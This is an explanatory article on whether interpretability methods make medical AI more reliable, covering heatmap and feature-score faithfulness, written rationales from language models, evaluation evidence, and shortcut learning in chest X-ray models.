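# What medical AI shows about whether interpretability makes AI more reliable in use

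## Medical AI, explanations and the steps from explanation to reliability

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to help people detect disease, estimate a patient's risk or choose a treatment. Much of it runs on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings. Engineers don't write these settings by hand, and nobody can read them as a set of rules. For about a decade, researchers have tried to make medical AI safer by attaching explanations to its outputs. They want to improve its interpretability, which is the degree to which people can find out, by any method, how a model reaches its outputs.

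Some developers of general-purpose AI models now place similar hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal components and how they cause its behaviour. Medical researchers started earlier and have tried explanations on real scans and with working clinicians, in a few cases during patient care. Their results are a useful guide to whether explaining an AI system makes it work better.

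### Kinds of medical AI in use

An image reader takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding, often with a probability. One such model read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians saw its prediction together with a heatmap. It appears in a systematic review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

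Risk-alert software instead uses laboratory values, vital signs and past diagnoses from the patient's record to estimate the chance of an event, and warns staff when the estimate passes a set level. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals have used it, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

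Language models produce text, such as a summary of the record, a list of possible diagnoses or an answer to a clinician's question. Aidoc's First Read analyses a chest X-ray and drafts the preliminary report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it "breakthrough" status in 2026 (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). That status gives the maker more contact with the agency during review, but does not permit it to sell the product. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent answers can leave out an important alternative diagnosis, build on a false premise in the question, or sound more certain than they should.

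The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 and cardiovascular medicine for 154. All but 61 came through the 510(k) route, under which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. None of the devices uses generative AI or a language model.

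Clinicians may still use language models, because the list leaves out a lot of software. US law exempts some decision-support programs from device regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. An explanation can therefore help keep a product outside FDA review. The condition requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but not that they do check it or make better decisions when they do.

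### How an image classifier learns, and how to score it

To build a pneumonia detector, developers gather many thousands of chest X-rays and label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often using the radiologist's original report. The network passes the brightness of every pixel through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a single score between 0 and 1. The settings of that arithmetic (the weights) start out random, so the first scores are random too. A training program compares each score with the label, calculates a penalty for the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this over all the training images many times. The developers then test the network on images they held back.

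Older systems depended on features that people had chosen in advance. Deep networks find their own patterns in the raw image, which gives them much of their accuracy but also makes them hard to interpret. Training reduces a penalty for wrong scores, regardless of why a score is right. If some mark on the film tends to appear with pneumonia in the training images, using it lowers the penalty just as well as using the lungs does. Such a cue is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data, but it is not a sign of the disease and fails elsewhere.

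To turn a score into a decision, someone picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software reports pneumonia. A false positive is a report of pneumonia in a patient who does not have it, and a false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

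Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. It catches 90 of the ill and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and raises a false alarm for the other 90, so half of its 180 alarms are wrong. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same model catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is right. This is one reason why a good accuracy figure from one hospital is a poor guide to how useful the same software will be in another.

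Two other measures are common. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the risks a model states match the actual risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease.

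The Epic alert performed poorly after release. In an older retrospective evaluation cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It also raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, which gave staff many alarms to deal with.

### Families of explanation and their readers

Explanations of medical AI come in several forms.

| Family | What the reader gets | Example |
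|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (saliency map) | An overlay marking the image regions said to have influenced the output | A red patch over the lower left lung |
| Feature scores | A number for how far each input pushed the output up or down | A sepsis alert that lists blood lactate first and heart rate second |
| Similar examples | Past cases that resemble this one, with their diagnoses | Four earlier skin photographs, three of them melanoma |
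| Counterfactual image | An altered copy of the scan for which the output changes | The same X-ray with the shadow removed, now scored as healthy |
| Concepts | Clinical terms that the model scores or responds to | "Irregular border", "landmark visible" |
| Written rationale | Reasons in sentences, usually from a language model | A paragraph on why pneumonia is likelier than heart failure |

Heatmaps are the most common type of explanation in imaging research. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used heatmaps or feature scores, 11 used examples (including counterfactual images) and six used concepts. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that works from the gradients in a network's last image-processing layer. Written rationales are mostly missing from these counts because the review covers images and excludes clinical text.

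Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces them after the model has given its output. A few models are inherently interpretable, meaning that a person can read the actual computation. Some concept models are designed for this. They first score the clinical terms, then compute the diagnosis from those scores alone. Mechanistic tools such as sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a few active features, are newer to medicine.

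Who reads the explanation matters as much as its form, because different readers can fix different things. A developer can look through thousands of explanations before release and retrain the model. An auditor at a regulator or on a hospital's safety team can refuse the product or have it withdrawn. A clinician has one patient and perhaps a minute, and can override one output. Patients can ask questions or decline a treatment, but they rarely have the means to judge a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues note that AI specialists tend to want transparency and traceability, while clinicians want help with the decision in front of them. Many explanation methods never reach a clinician. At the last stage of screening, the reviewers rejected 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

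### Five steps from explanation to reliability

Reliability here means how often a system, together with the people using it, gives correct results in actual use, including at new sites and on unusual cases. The definition includes the people because a mediocre model whose errors the staff regularly catch can be more reliable than a better model whose output everyone follows. It includes new sites because, as Baydili and colleagues point out, performance often drops when a model is applied to new populations, institutions and data.

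An explanation does not change any of this merely by existing. For it to improve reliability, five things have to happen:

1. The explanation matches the computation that produced the output (this property is faithfulness).
2. The fault shows in the explanation.
3. Someone, or some monitoring program, notices it.
4. The right correction follows.
5. Results in use improve.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. At the hospital that supplied the training images, most fractures came from the emergency department, where staff rested injured wrists on a foam pad that left a faint edge on the film. The model relies on that edge to detect fractures. The buying hospital rests every wrist on a pad, so the model raises many false alarms. Busy doctors follow most of them, and 20 of every 100 patients with an unbroken wrist go home in a cast.

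Suppose first that the heatmap is unfaithful. The method that draws it picks out sharp outlines in any picture, so it marks the bones regardless of what the model relied on. The doctors see a highlighted bone, which looks sensible, and the number stays at 20.

A faithful heatmap may be no more useful. The pad lies directly under the wrist, so the highlighted patch covers both, and nobody can tell from the patch which one triggered the alarm.

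The highlighted patch might instead be clearly on the pad, away from the arm, but the night-shift doctor has a full waiting room, reads the word "fracture" and never opens the overlay. A simple program could raise a warning whenever the highlighted area lies outside the arm, but in this case nobody has thought to write one.

Suppose a doctor notices that the network is relying on the pads and reports it. The developer crops the pads out of the training images and retrains the network on the same hospital's films, but it learns to use another sign of the emergency department, perhaps the exposure setting on the X-ray machine there, and the false alarms continue. The doctors could also overcorrect by ignoring the model even when it is right, and then they would miss fractures instead of applying needless casts. The hospital needs appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is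 right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Finally, the developer may retrain the model on films from a dozen hospitals so that it no longer depends on the pad, while the hospital that bought it keeps running the old version because nobody has scheduled the update. At that hospital, 20 patients in 100 still leave in a cast, even though the explanation fully served its purpose.

The risk of failure also compounds across the steps. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three.

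Without any explanation of the model, the hospital could detect the foam pad problem by comparing the model's alarms with the final diagnoses for a month and counting the mismatches. This would show that something was wrong but not why, and knowing the cause helps a developer choose the right correction. A fair test of an explanation is therefore what it adds to ordinary checking, which is a harder test than comparing it with doing nothing.

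### Grades of evidence

Studies of medical AI differ widely in how close they come to patient care. In a laboratory test, researchers work on the model or its explanations using stored data, and no clinician makes a decision. In a vignette study, clinicians assess prepared cases with and without the AI or its explanation, and researchers score their answers. The clinicians know that no patient depends on those answers. In a retrospective study, researchers run a finished model on the records of past patients. This is called external validation when the records come from hospitals or periods not used to develop the model. In live clinical use, the model runs while staff are treating patients. The strongest study of live use is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinicians get the AI.

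These grades are only a rough ranking. A retrospective test across ten hospitals can reveal more about performance at new sites than a live study on one ward. But only live use can test the whole chain, because it alone involves real workloads, real consequences and old software versions.

There is little evidence from live use of the devices themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices on the US market in December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered trial and three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, which has most of the devices that read images, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. The figure of 34 is probably too low, because the search relied on registry links in the FDA's summaries and would miss any trial that a summary did not cite. But an earlier count also found few trials.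 *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and lists six with a randomised trial. Of the 305 devices whose documents described how data were collected, 252 had only retrospective data.

The standard for generative AI is not yet settled. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA suggested a two-part examination loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests away from patients followed by confirmation in a clinical setting.

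Few studies test explanations in live clinical use. Ud Din and colleagues, who searched the literature up to November 2025, sorted 51 imaging studies by how close they were to practice. In eight, one to three specialists reviewed the explanations. Another 13 surveyed clinicians' opinions without measuring what they did. Twelve were controlled experiments with diagnostic tasks, ten combined such tasks with interviews, and four were technical studies of other kinds, such as eye-tracking. Only four (8%) were classed as live clinical use, a category that includes "near-real" patient encounters. The reviewers describe only one, the emergency department study, as a real-time deployment. They found no randomised controlled trial in clinical care. The median study had ten clinicians.

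Another weakness is what the studies measured. Forty-one of the 51 assessed whether clinicians understood the explanation and 36 whether they trusted the AI, but neither understanding nor trust is one of the five steps. A doctor can understand and trust a heatmap that has nothing to do with the model's computation. Thirty-six studies looked at diagnostic decisions, which are relevant to noticing and correcting faults, but only 11 considered whether explanations protect against wrong AI advice. Almost none measured what happened to patients afterwards, and none followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they became better at judging when to believe the AI.

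## Whether explanations report what the model computes

For an explanation to make a model more reliable, it must first be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Nobody can check this just by looking at the explanation, because a reader can only judge its plausibility, or how right it looks.

If an emergency department sees most of the pneumonia cases and has its own style of metal marker for labeling the side of the body on X-rays, a network could learn to detect the marker and ignore the lungs. Some COVID-19 detectors picked up cues of this kind. Given a chest X-ray with pneumonia at the base of one lung and the marker in the opposite upper corner, the network would correctly report pneumonia. If the heatmap highlighted the diseased lung, a radiologist who checked it would be satisfied. But the network would also report pneumonia for the next healthy patient whose X-ray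 had that marker.

Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that turns up most often in studies with clinicians, can produce exactly this result.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the method in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the pattern it detects occurs. Later layers apply filters to the earlier maps to detect more complex patterns. The end of the network combines the last set of maps into a score for each class, such as pneumonia.

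Grad-CAM starts from that score, y, and the last set of feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on.

1. For every cell of every map, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients across each map to get one weight for the whole channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j), where Z is the number of cells.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero: heatmap(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j)).

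The software then stretches this small grid over the original image and colours the grid. Step 3 removes negative totals because they count against the class, and the map is meant to show evidence for it.

Suppose that the network in the pneumonia example has only two channels, each with four cells, one for each quarter of the film. Channel 1 responds to bright patches and channel 2 to sharp edges. The network computes the score by multiplying each cell's value by its gradient and adding up the results.

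| Quarter of the film | Channel 1: value, gradient | Channel 2: value, gradient | Grad-CAM | Actual contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (marker) | 2, 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Upper right | 0, 0 | 1, −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Lower left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right (diseased lung) | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and those of channel 2 average −1. Grad-CAM therefore calculates 1 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 3 in the lower right and 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 in the upper left. In the upper right it gets −1, which it sets to zero. The diseased lung is three times as bright as the marker on the heatmap. But the lung contributes nothing to the score, which would stay at 4 if the lung's cells were set to zero. Setting the marker's cells to zero would lower the score to −4.

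The error comes from averaging the gradients: channel 1 matters only in the upper left, but its averaged weight applies everywhere, so the heatmap highlights every location where the channel is active. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. This gives the last column of the table (with the negative value removed). They prove that for networks ending in a single layer that weights every cell separately, HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score. The two methods agree for networks that average each feature map before the final weighting, because every cell of a channel then has the same gradient. Many common designs, including the standard ResNet and DenseNet, average this way,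 so the problem affects only some medical models.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used everyday photographs to test whether explanations highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use. They trained a network in which the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps had no connection to the output. The correct label was still among its top five predictions 87% of the time. They then made pictures with one object in the part the network could use and another of the same class in the part it could not. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted a large portion of the unused part.

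HiResCAM's map is exact for cells but only approximate for pixels, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image around its own position. In this experiment, cutting off nine of the 14 rows of cells therefore hid only 24% of the image.

*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), another laboratory study, also compared the two methods on the same model, scan and abnormality, and they often produced different maps. In five of the six network designs with reported scores, Grad-CAM's maps matched the relevant organ less well than the other method's. In the sixth, which averages its feature maps, the scores were identical.

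### Feature scores

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each input a score, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the output. An input's score is the average change it makes across all the orders.

Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 10% with no patient data, 30% with the blood lactate alone, 20% with the heart rate alone and 50% with both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 25. Heart rate adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 40, the gap between 10% and 50%.

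SHAP guarantees that its scores add up to the total, which Grad-CAM does not, but the way SHAP divides that total involves some choices. If 10 of 40 points arise only when two values are both present, SHAP splits those 10 equally between them, so a clinician who sees "25 and 15" cannot tell that the combination mattered. A model also cannot usually run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, and the scores depend on which patients it uses. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations to try, so most versions of SHAP approximate the scores.

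### Scrambling the model

One way to test an explanation method is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back until no trained weights remained, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. On new images it did no better than guessing, so its maps could not reflect any real relation between image and label.

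Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the map's values, which mark evidence for and against the class, no longer correlated with the original.

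Clinicians may like a map that fails this test. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly as an explanation. Sharp outlines of real anatomy look plausible regardless of what the network computed.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Grad-CAM passed, but it can still highlight areas that a network cannot use. In the two-channel example, random weights would change the gradients and therefore the map, so Grad-CAM would pass even though its original map was wrong. Whether failing the test shows a flaw in the method is also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label,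 Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to its edges, in which case similar maps are weak evidence against the method.

Researchers still use the test on newer designs and have asked a similar question about sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a variant of the vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and computes how much each should draw on the others. The maps changed greatly after scrambling, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Grad-CAM's record suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

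### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues ran four laboratory tests on eight saliency methods, using networks trained on two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection had 10,675 images for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it), and the other had 14,863 for pneumonia. The first two tests checked whether the maps matched experts' marks and whether the maps changed after the network's weights were scrambled. The other two checked whether the maps stayed similar when a second network, of the same design or a different one, learned the same task.

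None of the eight methods passed every test. In the scrambling test, a method passed if its map from the scrambled network resembled the original map less than maps of two different patients typically resemble each other. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both collections, in contrast to the 2018 result, which again suggests that whether a method passes depends on the images and the pass mark.

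The researchers scored how well each map located disease by classifying every pixel as diseased or not and computing the area under the precision-recall curve. A score of 1 means that the map ranks all the diseased pixels above all the others. For a baseline that ignored the patient, they averaged all the experts' marks in the training and validation images and used that average as the map for every film.

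| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' marks, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, agreed with the experts significantly better than the patient-blind average did. But it failed the scrambling test on both collections, which means its maps depended too little on what the model had learned. In two other methods, maps from a random network matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained one.

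Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on stored chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings to set the reference, and three others outlined the same films to show how far experts agree. The team measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the reference outline. They scored location only on films where the model had correctly detected the finding.

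Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its overlap was still about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower, and it was generally wider for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. But Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (partial collapse).

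The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The model detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may be wrong about what the model used, or it may be right and the model relied on something else, perhaps other signs of a very ill patient. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the map or the model is at fault.

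Any score based on experts' outlines measures faithfulness only if the model used the disease, which is usually what the explanation was supposed to find out. If the model relies on a metal marker instead, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score badly, while a misleading map that highlights the lung will score well.

Developers still report agreement with clinicians as evidence for their models. In a small laboratory evaluation for *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. They noted that 9% of the maps highlighted an irrelevant mark on the film. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review did not cover the model's errors, where a convincing map could do the most harm.

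### Disagreement between methods

If two methods explain the same output differently, a hospital needs a reason to believe one of them. A 2026 laboratory comparison, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, found that the best method depended on the measure. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights each location in the network's feature map separately, agreed best with pathologists' marks, while SHAP scored highest for faithfulness. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.52 for Grad-CAM++ and a faithfulness score of 0.61 for SHAP, on a benchmark of 220,026 image patches with 2,847 expert annotations.

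Researchers compute the faithfulness score by altering the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. This tests the model directly, without relying on an expert's opinion of which pixels should matter. But the output may fall partly because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and the score depends on what researchers replace the pixels with.

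Transformers, a newer type of network, compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on the others, and software can display these weights as a map. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) compared such maps with Grad-CAM maps from an older 3D network. A radiologist rated the maps without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 150 from the older network, only 37 highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. In this study, the transformer's maps showed the radiologist the lesion's location better.

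Attention weights describe one stage of the model's computation, and later layers can amplify or ignore that stage's output. Better localization therefore does not make attention a faithful explanation. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* cautions that attention in language models does not always match the features that influenced the output.

### What a correct location leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image mattered to the model, not why they mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced Grad-CAM. Their map could locate a cat but was too coarse to show why the network had called it a "tiger cat". To bring out the stripes, they combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed the 2018 scrambling tests.

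The problem is worse on a chest X-ray. On a film 35 centimetres wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 heatmap covers a square about 2.5 centimetres wide, which may include several things, such as pneumonia, a rib and the edge of a tube. The model could also have used the right shadow but misclassified it, for example by treating an old scar as an active infection. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that maps may mark regions that correlate with the label without being valid evidence of disease. Some findings also have no single location. Doctors recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and a red patch over the heart does not show whether the model made that comparison.

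Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue more generally against post hoc explanation. If a second, simpler model matched everything the first one computed, it would be the first model, and nobody would need an explanation. A separate explanation must therefore leave something out or get something wrong. HiResCAM partly answers this argument, because for certain networks it calculates exactly how much each cell contributed to the score without reproducing the rest of the computation. So an explanation can be faithful on a narrow question, but clinicians often care about the broader question of whether the model recognised the disease.

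### Written rationales

A language model can explain its diagnosis in text, which Afroogh and colleagues call a self-explanation. The text can name the shadow, describe its edges and give reasons why pneumonia is more likely than a scar, so it seems to solve the problem of location. It still needs the same test of faithfulness as a heatmap because it is also output from the model.

Models commonly explain their answers in two ways. A model may answer first and justify the answer afterwards, in which case the justification cannot have caused the answer. Or it may write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Those steps affect the answer and often make it more accurate, but they can leave out other things that influenced it.

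Suppose a language model is given the notes of a patient with chest pain and suggests a clot in the lung, citing a fast heart rate and a recent long flight. A researcher then adds one line to the notes: "Referring doctor suspects a panic attack." The model now answers "panic attack" and cites the patient's age and history of anxiety. If the rationale doesn't mention the referring doctor's opinion, it omits what changed the answer, even if every fact it cites is true. To measure faithfulness, the researcher would repeat this test over many cases and count how often the rationale mentions the added line when that line changes the answer. They would also rerun the original notes several times, because a language model's answer may change by chance.

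In a second test, the researcher changes a step in the chain of thought, for instance by deleting the mention of the long flight, and lets the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, the model probably did not depend on them. If the answer changes, the step had some influence, but the chain of thought may still omit other influences.

Specialists disagree on how much weight to give these texts. *Clinical AI in Radiology* presents chain of thought as a way to reveal a model's intermediate reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) reject that view in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, using medicine as their main example. They cite studies in which the written steps did not meaningfully represent how a model reached its output. They add that many users see only a summary of the chain of thought, and that a smaller model may have written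 that summary. They conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons.

This position paper has no experiment of its own, so it does not show how often medical rationales mislead. Its recommendation also goes further than its argument supports. A clinician can check the patient's record for a long flight, and that check is useful even if the flight played no part in the model's answer, because it tests the medical case for the diagnosis. But it gives little indication of how the model will behave with the next patient.

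Researchers can also measure the influence of words without asking the model. TokenSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP described in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, scores every word or word fragment in the input by its effect on the output. In the chest-pain case, a high score for the referring doctor's line would show an influence that the rationale had left out, but not how the model used the line.

### Heatmaps as a way to find the lesion

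Defenders of saliency maps can argue that a map that draws a radiologist's attention to a small nodule is useful even if it doesn't faithfully report the model's computation. The maps also require less labeling work, because the network learns from labels for whole images and nobody has to outline thousands of lesions by hand. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects in photographs. The benchmark counts an image as a failure if either the network's label or the box around the object is wrong. For the network's top prediction, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of images, including the 30.4% of all images that the network labeled incorrectly. An earlier method that required a change to the network failed on 57.2%.

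Explanation maps on scans can agree well with radiologists' outlines. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and the outlines on 912 stored CT images, with the map's brightest point on the lesion 91% of the time. The paper also reports a vignette study in which three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them. The radiologists always read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain may have come from reading it a second time.

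Using saliency maps to locate lesions is reasonable, but it means no longer claiming that the map explains the model. The alternative is a network trained to locate lesions, and in Arun and colleagues' tests such networks located disease better than all eight saliency methods. They recommend using one whenever the user wants to know the location. Saliency maps still have an advantage where expert outlines are too expensive to collect, provided that someone has measured how often the maps miss. Even then, a map that highlights the right place is not evidence that the classifier used the lesion to reach its diagnosis.

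## Shortcut learning and what exposed it

A classifier that gives the right diagnosis without using the lesion is usually relying on a shortcut. Researchers have documented shortcuts in models for X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Their papers on the best-known cases describe what first raised suspicion and how much explanations helped.

### What counts as a shortcut

Shortcuts work on the training data but fail elsewhere. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a shortcut as a correlation that the model learns but a third factor produces. For instance, hospitals differ both in the metal markers that appear on their films and in how many of their patients are ill, so a model can learn to predict illness from the marker.

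Standard testing tends to miss shortcuts because developers usually take their test images from the same collection as their training images. The cue is then present in both, so the model scores well. Average accuracy therefore overstates how well such models will perform on new data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

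An indirect sign, unlike a shortcut, still holds at other hospitals. For example, thin bones on a chest X-ray are not part of heart failure, but they suggest that the patient is old, and heart failure is more common in older people everywhere. A model that uses the bones therefore has weak but real evidence.

A chest drain is a tube that lets out the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors everywhere use drains for this, so a model that only detected drains could do well at identifying pneumothorax in many new hospitals. But patients get a drain only after someone has diagnosed the problem, and the model is needed for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned that a model which exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still have little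 clinical use.

"Elsewhere" therefore has to include patients at an earlier stage of care as well as patients in other hospitals. A practical test is whether the cue would be on the image if nobody yet suspected the disease. A drain would not be, so it is a shortcut. Treatment can also leave traces in patient records. The pneumonia risk model rated asthma as protective because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively.

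### Chest drains

A radiologist found the drain problem by reading through a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a retrospective test of a research model on a public collection of chest X-rays. The radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed were in patients without a drain, and then labeled the test cases by whether the patient had one.

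The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, these easier cases dominated the overall figure. They were also less urgent, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

This gap does not quite prove that the model was detecting drains, because doctors often leave a small collapse undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence from two public collections. Its model gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with a drain even when the patient had no pneumothorax.

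Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed, without using heatmaps, that simple software could have helped the radiologist. The software sorted the pneumothorax films into clusters by the network's internal activity. Drains appeared in 84% of the films in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

### Pneumonia across hospitals

Zech and colleagues tested whether a chest X-ray model would work outside the hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on. They believed nobody had done this before. Their retrospective study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. No clinic used the models, which were built for research.

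| Source of training films | Source of test films | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 |
| Both | Both, pooled | 0.931 |
| Both | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Both | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Both | Indiana | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films but did much worse on each hospital's films separately, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of all the pneumonia films, and NIH supplied 80% of the films without pneumonia. With this split, a model can reach a high AUC just by giving every Mount Sinai film a higher score than every NIH film. A rule that did only this, ignoring the images, reached 0.861.

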